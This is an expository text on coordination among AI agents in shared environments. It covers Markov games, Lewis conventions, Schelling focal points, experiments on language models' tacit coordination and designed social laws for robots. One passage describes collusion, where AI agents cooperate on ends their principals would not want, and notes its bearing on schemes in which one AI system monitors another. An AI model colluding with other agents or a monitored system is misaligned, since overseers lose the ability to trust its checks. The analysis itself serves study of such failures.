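# Coordination and value learning among AI agents that share an environment

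## Agents, shared environments and the problem of choosing together

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers that act in the same environment, so that what each one achieves depends partly on what the others do. Examples include cars on a road, trading programs in a market, assistants that book meetings in the same calendars, and coding tools that edit the same files. The mathematics used to study these systems comes mostly from game theory, which economists and mathematicians developed in the twentieth century to analyse choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Computer scientists adopted it when they began to write programs that had to act alongside other decision-makers.

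An agent here is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. This definition includes even a thermostat, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tend to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledge that the boundary is unclear. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A hospital that runs ten delivery robots is one principal with ten agents, while two self-driving cars at a junction usually act for two principals who have never met.

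A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. It can be a short list of instructions or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and it can be random, giving each action a probability. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward, without needing to be told which action was correct.

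Researchers usually use an agent's "values" to mean its reward function, or the reward function that would best explain its behavior. This is convenient but a little dangerous, because people's values do not come as numbers and a designer can easily write a reward that leaves out something the principal cares about. A reward function is an even poorer description of the values of a language-model agent, which is a large language model (a program that learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it) that can use tools and act over many steps. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, but once in use the agent typically works from written instructions, without a running score.

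### From one agent to several

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for example, a robot's position and remaining charge) and a set of actions. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. The agent's task is to find a policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. At least one policy without randomness is optimal from every state.

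Now add a second robot. The single-agent model has no place for it except inside the transition function, along with the doors and the slippery floor. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this view "solipsistic" and proposed a replacement from game theory, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953. (Littman had a video game called "sumo" in mind at the time, as he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*.)

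The replacement is the Markov game. In the version that *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on balancing an AI agent's safety against its autonomy, uses, the agents share the states and the discount factor, but each agent i has its own set of actions. All agents act at once, and their choices make up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The next state depends on the joint action, through P(s′ | s, a), and so does each agent's own reward, Rᵢ(s, a). Agent i's prospects from a starting state s are then

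Vᵢ(s) = E[ Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

and the expectation depends on everybody's policy. With one agent, the model shrinks back to a Markov decision process. With one state and one round, it becomes the kind of payoff table that game theorists use.

Agent i controls only its own action. If every other agent j follows a policy πⱼ, then the world that agent i experiences has the transition function

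Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others, the sum runs over every combination of those actions, and the product runs over every other agent. The other agents' policies sit inside the formula, so from agent i's side they are part of the environment. As long as they stay fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can solve it by ordinary means. When another agent changes its policy, Pᵢ changes too, although no wall or door has moved, and this can make learning unstable.

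How good a policy is therefore depends on the other agents in the environment. Littman's experiment illustrates this with two programs playing simplified football on a four-by-five grid. One used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run worth of each action, and kept no record of what its opponent did. After training for a million steps against a player that moved at random, it won 99.4% of its games against the random player, 26.1% against a simple hand-written one, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. The challenger could shut it out because its policy was deterministic, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Programs that planned for the worst possible opponent, and randomised where necessary, won 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them.

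Letting one controller choose for every agent is sometimes the right approach, and it turns the problem back into a single-agent one. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots with six moves each have 216 joint actions, and ten have about 60 million. Robots out of radio contact also cannot receive the controller's commands. Cars with different owners have no common controller, nor any agreed reward for one to maximise.

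### Two robots in a corridor

Robot A is heading north along a corridor and robot B is heading south. Each must choose to keep to its own left or its own right, at the same moment and without any signal. If the choices match, the robots take opposite walls, pass, and earn 1 each. If the choices differ, they meet head-on at the same wall and earn 0 each. The table gives A's reward first.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
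|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. If Uᵢ is agent i's expected reward, the condition is that Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

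When both robots keep left or both keep right, a robot that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. When one keeps left and the other keeps right, a robot that switches alone raises its payoff from 0 to 1. So there are two pure equilibria, both left and both right, where "pure" means that neither robot randomises.

In a third equilibrium, both robots choose at random. Suppose B keeps left with probability q. A's expected payoff is then q from keeping left and 1 − q from keeping right. A does best by always keeping left if q is above ½, and by always keeping right if q is below ½. A can randomise without loss only when q is exactly ½, because the two sides then have the same expected payoff. The same reasoning applies to B, so in this mixed equilibrium each robot keeps left with probability ½. They match with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so each gets an average payoff of ½, half what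 each would get if they always matched. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if B favours left even slightly, A's best reply is to keep left every time.

The robots would be no better off if both knew the table perfectly, each knew that the other knew it, and both could compute without limit. Swapping "left" and "right" leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping left is equally an argument for keeping right. A robot following a rule that uses only the payoffs and treats the two sides alike can only toss a coin. Reasoning about B doesn't help A either. A should keep left if B will, but that depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what A expects of B, and so on without ever reaching a fact that favours one side. That fact has to come from outside the table: a message, a history of past encounters, a rule imposed on both robots, or a feature of the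 scene that makes one side stand out (a focal point).

Roboticists meet this difficulty in practice. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, survey methods for getting robots through doorways, hallways and blind corners. They note that two robots with the same incentives and information have several equally good ways past each other, and can deadlock or oscillate unless something breaks the symmetry. For example, if two robots meet at the west wall of a hallway and both follow the rule "if blocked, try the other side", they will both cross to the east wall, block each other again, and both cross back.

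The robots can escape the loop if each tosses a coin to choose a side at every attempt. The chance that they are still stuck after k attempts is (½)ᵏ, and they need two attempts on average. If passing earns 1 and each delay discounts it by γ, tossing coins is worth 1/(2 − γ), or about 0.91 at γ = 0.9, compared with 1 for robots that pass on the first attempt. Choosing at random therefore works nearly as well as having an agreed side when a mismatch causes only a short delay. It is much worse for two cars approaching each other at motorway speed, because they get only one attempt and a coin toss fails half the time.

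Agents that share a goal can also coordinate by talking. One announces its side and the other follows, and as Hammond and colleagues point out, neither has a reason to lie or deviate. The hard cases are those where a message would arrive too late or use too many resources, or where the agents do not realise there is anything to settle.

### When the robots' interests differ

Cables along the east wall would make the west side faster. If both robots then keep left, A gets the west wall and earns 2, while B bumps over the cables and earns 1. If both keep right, A earns 1 and B earns 2. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, both still earn 0.

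The two pure equilibria remain, but each robot now does better in a different one. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot heads for the west wall two-thirds of the time. They pass in only four encounters out of nine, and each earns an average of ⅔, less than the 1 it would earn by giving way to a partner that always took the west side. Littman's 1994 paper covered only zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is always the other's loss. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* extended the framework to general-sum games, in which the rewards can add up to any total. The corridor with cables is a general-sum game, as are most dealings between agents that serve different people.

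Communication also helps less here, since each robot gains by announcing that it will take the west wall whatever the other does. In the opening example of *GameChat* (2025), a method that lets robots negotiate through language models, one robot is going to a hospital and the other to a grocery store. They deadlock unless they can communicate, in which case the robot with the more urgent errand goes first. That depends on the robots reporting their urgency honestly, and rival courier firms would have little reason to build robots that did so.

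Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of such systems by whether the agents' objectives coincide and whether their cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents with the same clear objective fail to align their behaviour. A blocked corridor without cables is a pure example. The objective must be shared and not merely symmetric, so two runners who both want the gold medal do not have the same objective.

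The report includes a small experiment on this. The experimenters trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling to the left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. We can infer little about real traffic from these rates, because the experimenters deliberately trained the models to conflict and the models are now old. But each driver was following a good rule, and testing either one only with copies trained on the same rule would not have revealed a problem.

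Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the agents' objectives differ but overlap. An outcome is on the frontier if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Both ways of passing in the cabled corridor are on it, even if one robot's owner dislikes the result, and a collision is off it. The definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing, as well as some equilibria. Suppose two robots on a crowded ward can each drive fast or slow. Each scores 3 if both go slow and 1 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. A robot scores more by going fast whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go fast, which gives each of them 1 when both could have had 3.

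Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The standard example is a market in which sellers' pricing programs keep prices high together. The agents do well, but the customers, who do not appear in the payoff table, lose. Older definitions rely on secrecy and intent, but Hammond and colleagues doubt that anyone can ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm. They also count it as collusion when agents with compatible goals work together on something their principals would not want. This matters for safety schemes that rely on one AI system to check another. They separately treat failures that come from incompetence or from weaknesses an attacker can exploit.

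They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another, whereas greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. That seems right, except that better reasoning alone doesn't help the robots in the corridor. The improvement would have to come from better communication channels and more shared background.

The corridor example leaves three questions open. The first is which standard behaviour (any rule of conduct that agents expect one another to follow) the agents should use when several rules would serve equally well, and how they come to share it. The second is whose values each agent should serve, since somebody had to choose the numbers in the table and people rarely write down their own. The third is what happens when all the agents adapt at once. The derivations above held one robot's policy fixed while the other chose its best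 reply, so nothing so far guarantees that agents learning at the same time will settle on either wall.

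## Conventions and focal points

A habit that both robots already share would settle which wall each takes in the corridor. Drivers in each country solve the same problem by keeping to one side, and nobody has to believe that it is the better side. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such habits in *Convention* (1969). He was motivated partly by the puzzle that the first speakers cannot have agreed on what their words meant, because they had no words to agree in. He therefore looked for a definition of convention that requires no agreement, spoken or tacit.

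### Lewis's definition

Take a group of agents that keep meeting in the same kind of situation, and a regularity R in what they do there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, R is a convention if the following holds whenever the situation arises:

1. All members of the group follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
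4. As long as no more than one member departs from R, every member wants the whole group to follow it.
5. There is another regularity, R′, that nobody could follow at the same time as R. If no more than one member departed from R′, every member would want the whole group to follow that instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final definition allows occasional exceptions, so keeping right is still a convention even if a few drivers keep left.

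| Condition | Driving on the right | A shared file format | A rule against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conformity | Nearly complete | Nearly complete | Common, with many exceptions |
| 2. Expectation | Yes | Yes | Only partly, since people fit locks |
| 3. Similar preferences | Yes, everyone wants a single side | Roughly, though a firm may favour its own format | No, thief and owner rank the outcomes differently |
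| 4. Preference for full conformity | Yes, one car on the wrong side endangers everybody | Yes, nobody else can open the odd program's files | No, a thief gains when everyone else refrains |
| 5. An alternative | Yes, the left | Yes, another format | No, where everyone steals, nobody wants the last honest person to start |
| Common knowledge | Yes | Among the developers, perhaps not among the programs | People know the rule, but conditions 3 to 5 fail |

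Condition 4 is stronger than equilibrium because Lewis also requires that no agent wants anyone else to change their action. Driving on the right meets this requirement, since a driver on the right does not want to meet a car on the left. Theft has the same structure as the case of the two ward robots, which each scored more by going fast whatever the other did, so something besides self-interest has to sustain a rule against theft.

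The economist Robert Sugden objects that Lewis's definition leaves out conventions of property. Suppose two robots want the same charging bay, which is worth 2. If they share it, each gets 1. If one insists and the other yields, they get 2 and 0, and if both insist, they damage each other and get −1 each. Now suppose both follow the rule "insist if you were there first, otherwise yield". The newcomer gets 0 by yielding and would get −1 by insisting, while the first robot gets 2 by insisting and would get 1 by sharing. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it is self-enforcing, like keeping right. It is also arbitrary, because "the later arrival keeps the bay" would be just as stable. But it fails condition 4, because each robot would do better if the others yielded even when they had arrived first.

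The file format raises a different difficulty because a program that writes dates as year, month, day only because a programmer fixed that order has no expectations or preferences. If there is a convention, it holds among the programmers. The demand for knowledge may be too strong even for people. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak by convention, though none of them knows of an alternative.

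### Convention, norm, social law and protocol

Conventions, norms, social laws and protocols differ in why agents follow them. An agent follows a convention because the others do and it would do worse by departing alone. It follows a norm, a shared rule about what one must or must not do, at least partly because a breach brings disapproval or punishment. A social law is a restriction that a designer imposes in advance, and an agent may obey it only because the designer left it no way to disobey. A protocol fixes which messages agents exchange, in what form and in what order, and an agent that ignores it usually fails to communicate.

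One rule can belong under several of these headings. Keeping right is a convention, but it is also a norm because drivers blame anyone who breaks it. A company that builds the rule into its cars makes it a social law for them. The rule against theft is a norm among people, and a warehouse owner could make it a social law for robots by programming each one never to lift a load assigned to another. A file format becomes a protocol once somebody writes down its specification, though everybody may use that specification rather than another purely by convention.

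Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms. Once a convention exists, others expect you to conform and prefer that you do, so they will reproach you if you don't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency doesn't make norms part of what a convention is, since rational agents could follow a convention without blaming anyone. Software agents probably come closest to her example. Gilbert also described the opposite case, a circle of friends in which one should send a thank-you note after dinner but hardly anyone does.

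The distinction affects how a rule can change. Drivers need to switch sides of the road together, because anyone who switches alone risks a crash, whereas a norm against theft can weaken one person at a time, because a thief who goes unpunished gains.

### Focal points

Lewis's conditions explain why a convention lasts once it exists, but not how two agents without one could choose the same option. The economist Thomas Schelling, on whose work Lewis drew, had addressed that problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York City on a given day, with no time or place arranged and no way to communicate. Any place and hour would work if both people chose them. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

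Grand Central stood out to the students as a place where people meet, and each could expect the other to notice this. A meeting there was worth no more than a meeting in a bar. Schelling called such an option a focal point. In another of his questions, two people each claimed part of $100 and got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Focal points depend on who is choosing, though, and a visitor who had never heard of Grand Central would go somewhere else.

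The success of Schelling's students is a problem for the theory of rational choice, because the argument that left the two corridor robots tossing a coin implies that the students should have failed too. Its steps are these:

1. Each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows that the other knows all this. Nothing else bears on the choice.
2. A rational player chooses whatever is best for itself, given what it expects the other to do.
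3. The options are equivalent, so a reason drawn from the payoffs for choosing one is equally a reason for choosing any other.
4. Expectations cannot break the tie. A has reason to expect Grand Central from B only if B has reason to choose it, and B has reason to choose it only if B expects it from A.

It follows that rationality gives the players no reason to prefer any option, so they can only pick at random. With a thousand possible meeting places, they would meet once in a thousand attempts on average. People do far better, so at least one step of the argument must be false of people. The main explanations of focal points differ on which step is false.

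On the simplest account of salience, names and settings affect the choice because people notice that one option stands out and take it. But the fact that an option stands out gives me a reason to choose it only if I expect you to choose it too, and you will choose it only if you expect me to, so our expectations form a regress. Salience therefore describes which option people choose better than it explains why choosing it is rational.

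**Levels of reasoning.** The regress could also stop at a player who doesn't reason. A level-0 player picks on impulse, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a version of this idea, each player assumes that the others are spread over the levels below its own. If impulse favours Grand Central even slightly, a level-1 player goes there every time. The theory's weakness is that its predictions depend on level-0 impulses, which it has to assume rather than explain. It also implies that people who are trying to match will converge on whatever people tend to pick when they aren't trying to match, which sometimes doesn't happen.

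**Team reasoning** changes the idea of rationality itself by having each player ask "what should we do?" and then do its part. Suppose two people must choose the same square from three blue ones and a red one, and have no shared way to tell the blue ones apart. If both follow the rule "take a blue square", they match a third of the time. If both follow "take the red square", they always match, so a team would adopt the second rule. The objection is that much of the evidence for team reasoning has a simpler explanation. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) points out that a player who expects a partner to choose at random, and responds as well as possible, will often make the same choice as a team reasoner. If matching on one option is worth 10 and matching on another is worth 5, the first is the better choice against a random partner (5 on average against 2.5). This explanation doesn't work for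 Schelling's original problem, however, because every meeting place in New York is equally good against a random partner.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that tested two competing explanations of focal points. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People may well use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the question.

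### The same questions put to language models

The two experiments were run in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 participants and 14 questions in each set. A typical question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, all worth the same number of points. The instructions had three versions: in "pick", participants simply chose an option; in "guess", they tried to name a partner's choice; and in "coordinate", both partners scored only if they chose the same option.

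In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to more than 20 models. Their main results cover seven whose weights anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama 3, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. They asked each model each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. Under "guess" and "coordinate", they told the model that its partner was another language model. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the pattern now matters more than the exact scores.

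The measure is the coordination index, the probability that two members of a group, drawn at random, chose the same option. If n agents answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where the sum runs over the options. Suppose six agents answer the question about times of the week, and four choose Saturday night, one Friday lunchtime and one Monday morning. The index is (4 × 3 + 0 + 0)/(6 × 5) = 12/30 = 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 5 × 0.4 = 2. Random choice scores 1 on average, and complete agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

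Suppose instead that three agents choose Saturday night and three choose Friday lunchtime. The index is again (3 × 2 + 3 × 2)/30 = 0.4. So the same score can come from a group with one clear favourite or from a group split evenly between two choices.

The table gives average normalised scores. "Plain" is the original wording, and "culture" is a modified prompt that told the model to choose as someone from the city would. Each family's score pools the answers of its models.

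| | People | Llama, plain | Llama, culture | Qwen, plain | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

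Within a family, the models matched or beat people in almost every case. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models still beat people under "pick" and roughly matched them in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate".

The models' lead under "pick" is weak evidence of skill, because people who are free to choose follow their own tastes and scatter, whereas the models give similar answers whether or not they are asked to match. A better sign of skill is how much a group improves when it is asked to coordinate. In Nottingham, people clearly changed how they chose once matching counted, while the models changed little. Scores rose from 1.20 to 2.18 for people, from 2.21 to 2.50 for Llama and from 1.99 to 2.14 for Qwen.

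### Where the models failed

The models failed on some questions where people tended to agree. When asked to coordinate on a time of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, and the models tended to choose whichever came first in the list. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which doesn't help them coordinate with a partner who hasn't checked for primes.

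The oddest case was a choice of prize from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People coordinated on money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.8 they scored when picking without trying to coordinate.

Aharon and colleagues found that raising GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium or high produced no clear gain and some losses. The larger model's logs often contained long justifications that ended in an arbitrary rule such as "take the first option". Because the experimenters shuffled the list, that rule led to different answers in different runs. This is roughly consistent with the argument about equivalent options. Agents can use reasoning to work out the consequences of a shared expectation, but without one, more reasoning only produces more candidates, and fewer partners will think of a clever candidate like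 the prime number.

The "culture" prompt supplied an expectation that raised the models' scores on the times of the week to between 4.67 and 4.78 out of 5, with nearly every answer being Saturday night. It did not help with the list that included Florida. On that list, a different prompt, which recommended the option most unlike the others, led the models to choose Ontario, the only Canadian entry, almost unanimously. The models coordinated very well with each other, but choosing Ontario would not help them meet a person in Florida.

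The gain from the culture prompt may not come from culture alone, because under "guess" and "coordinate" the prompt also changed the partner from another language model to a human from the city. However, scores also rose under "pick", where there is no partner. The scores in the table measure agreement among models, not between models and people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and from GPT-oss-120B, the Nottingham "coordinate" score was 0.87 lower than for people alone. With the culture prompt, it was still 0.49 lower. The prompt can also fail, as when GPT-oss was told to think like someone from Nottingham and to reason at length, and often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league.

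The models did well in a game with a more obvious cue. In the Bargaining Table, two players see disks of different values on a board and separately assign each disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Giving each disk to the nearer player is a natural solution. Pairs of people earned a combined total of about 51 points over the whole set of games, compared with about 61 when GPT-oss was paired with recorded human play. The larger GPT-oss did better than the smaller one, but extra reasoning again did not improve the results.

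A test on 65 real searches for missing hikers gave a weaker result. Prompts about where people tend to go improved the models' predictions by at most 11 metres on average. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a landmark, the average error fell by 170 metres from 2,580. However, GPT-5.5 was given the hiker's location when it made that judgement, and a search team would not have this information.

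### When developers' models notice different things

Aharon and colleagues also formalize the problem by giving each player a salience function, which assigns every equilibrium a number for how much it stands out. If two players share the function, a small random disturbance that they also share is enough to break any tie, so both choose the same option. If their functions differ, they may have no common focal point, because the option that stands out most to one player can stand out least to the other. They can still match if one option is special for both, as the red square was among the blue ones.

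Models from different developers train on much of the same text, so one might expect their salience functions to be similar. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough measure of this similarity. It asked five models from five developers to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts. They did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where the answer was Paris, and worse on open-ended ones. The best model, GPT-5, matched an average of 1.84 of its four partners. The five models' totals imply that two models drawn at random agreed on about 43% of prompts. That is far above chance for free-text answers, but too low for tasks such as driving, where agents need to coordinate reliably.

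A group's average score can hide the fact that some of its members never match. Suppose the two camps in the earlier example are agents from two developers, and one developer's agents always say Saturday night while the other's always say Friday lunchtime. The normalised index is 2, not far from what people scored in Nottingham, but agents from different developers never match. A developer that tested only its own agents would get the maximum score of 5.

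*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a signalling game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off to tell its partner which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first agent can instead pay to remove a wall, which lets the partner see the animal and guarantees 5. If the agents interpret the light the same way with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average, so it beats removing the wall only when p is above 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for a cat, and GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the guaranteed 5.

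Gemini acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no inherent basis for either reading, but went ahead anyway. The agents failed partly because they were too confident in their own sense of what was obvious. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, also changed what several models did, although the payoffs stayed the same. Two agents that read the same website in different languages might therefore fail to coordinate, even if they came from the same developer.

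Copies of one model do have an advantage in some games. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires everyone to take a risk together, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents from four different model families never succeeded without communication, while agents from a single family cooperated 52.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence about focal points than the signalling game, because one outcome in a stag hunt is better than the other and the agents may have differed in their willingness to take risks.

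Similarity between agents helps only when they need to do the same thing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds without communication. Many models did well when the game rewarded making the same choice. But when it rewarded different choices, as with two robots that need separate charging bays, several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible result because each copy reasoned its way to the same bay.

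Developers could try to give their agents a common reference point. The culture prompt did this in a small way by telling every model which city's habits to consult. Any well-documented city would work if all the developers named the same one, so the choice of city is a convention in Lewis's sense. Agents could also take the tie-breaker from their surroundings. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents derived their convention from the scene in front of them and succeeded as often with a partner running a different model as with a copy. However, both agents had to read the scene by the same rule, which someone had given them beforehand.

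## Social laws and protocols set in advance

A designer who can reach all the agents beforehand can give them the same rule, so they don't need a focal point. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, worked out which rules are worth giving. One of their examples was a project to put about 100 mobile robots in a Stanford building, where members of the department would each program their own. No single programmer could write the code for all the robots, or would want to rewrite it whenever one joined or left. If the robots instead negotiated over every encounter, they might have little time for anything else. A social law is a compromise between these approaches. It forbids some actions but lets each programmer choose among the rest and rely on the others to obey it.

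### What makes a law useful

In the formal model, a constraint is a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where condition φ holds. A social law L is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The transition function T(s, a, L) gives the set of states an agent might end up in if it takes action a in state s while law L is in force. There can be several such states because the agent doesn't know what the others are doing. If L forbids a in s, the set is empty. A stricter law can remove states from the set but never add any.

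Robot A is heading north along a corridor. Without a law, keeping right may take A to the north end or into robot B, depending on what B does. If a law forbids every robot to keep left, keeping right can only take A to the north end. The law removes one of A's actions but lets A be sure of what B will do. A law against all movement would prevent collisions, but it would also stop A from reaching the north end.

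Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition of a useful law excludes both kinds of failure. The designer first lists the "focal states" (unrelated to Schelling's focal points), the states that agents may need to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from s₁ to s₂, whatever legal actions the other agents take. The definition doesn't limit how long the plan takes, so agents can still be very slow to reach their goals under a useful law.

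### Traffic laws on a grid

Their case study has m robots on an n × n grid of points, like the aisles of a warehouse. The robots all act at the same time, each moving to a neighbouring point or staying put. Two robots collide if they are on the same point. A normal move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is more than 1.

The simplest law suits robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot moves without stopping along the same closed path, which snakes through every point of the n × n grid. Since they all advance together, the gaps between them never change and they never collide. But a robot whose destination is one point behind it has to travel almost the entire path, which takes nearly n² steps.

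Robots that can detect a neighbour one point away can do much better. Traffic Law 2 covers the grid with one-way streets, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and robots on columns have priority in a tie. The blocks between the streets measure 2m × 2m points. A robot whose destination is inside a block enters at a fixed point and waits there for a little over 2n time units. It then has exactly 4m − 2 steps to visit its destination and reach a fixed point on the way out, so a robot that entered earlier always stays ahead.

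Under this law, a trip that would take a robot t steps alone on the grid takes t + 2n steps, plus terms that become negligible on a large grid. The guarantee holds when the number of robots is at most on the order of √n. Long trips use almost no extra energy, because a robot can switch itself off while it waits. If restarting takes little energy, the designer can drop the long wait, and the trip takes about ct steps.

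The table applies these guarantees to a grid with n = 1,000 and a destination 1,000 steps away, and ignores the smaller terms.

| Law | How the robots move | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | One snaking path, no sensing | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Traffic Law 2 | One-way streets, with a long wait inside blocks | About 3,000 |
| Traffic Law 3 | The same without the wait, at c = 1.5 | About 1,500 |
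| Traffic Law 5 | A circuit of the whole grid, no sensing, for up to nearly n robots | Up to 4,000 |

Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that can accelerate cheaply may be a better investment than a sophisticated communication scheme. The figures assume that every robot obeys the laws and never malfunctions. If a robot broke down on the snaking path, the one behind could not see it and would hit it.

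### Why finding a useful law is hard

People designed these traffic laws by hand. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a huge number of other problems, which researchers have sought for decades.

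Their proof turns 3-SAT, a puzzle known to be hard, into a search for a law. In 3-SAT, the solver is given clauses such as "x or y or not-z" and must make each variable true or false so that at least one part of every clause holds. In the proof, an agent must travel from state 1 to the final state, and each step corresponds to one clause. At the clause "x or y or not-z", the agent can try the action x, y or not-z. Each action moves it forward only if the law forbids the opposite action, so x works only if not-x is forbidden.

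The designer therefore has to forbid exactly one action from each pair, since both actions are useless if neither is forbidden, and the agent can't take either if both are. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ ways to choose, about a million billion, and a prohibition that lets the agent proceed at one state can block it at another. Finding a useful law also solves the puzzle, so it must be at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

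A designer needs to find a useful law only once, before the system starts, and has time for a long computation. Many real agents also have a structure that makes the search easier. For example, a robot's state may split into separate components, such as its location, orientation and arm position, and a law about closing windows doesn't affect where it can drive. If each component has only a few possible states and depends on only a few laws, and the number of components grows slowly enough, a computer can find a useful law in reasonable time. Some good laws, such as keeping to the right, are obvious enough to need no search.

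### Promises and when to break them

A social law applies all the time, but agents also coordinate through particular promises. In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings calls a pledge to do something a "commitment" and uses "convention", in a different sense from Lewis's, for a rule about when to reconsider a commitment and what to do then.

Suppose robot A has promised to bring a pump that robot B needs for a repair. Under one of Jennings's sample conventions, A reconsiders and drops the commitment if it has delivered the pump, if delivery has become impossible, or if the reason for the delivery no longer holds. If A succeeded, it informs every robot whose work is related. If it gave up, it must inform B, which cannot finish without the pump, but it informs robots that would only have found the pump useful if the communication channel has spare capacity.

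The duty to inform matters most when agents pursue a goal together. When one member of a search party finds the missing object, the others don't know the search is over and will keep looking until it tells them.

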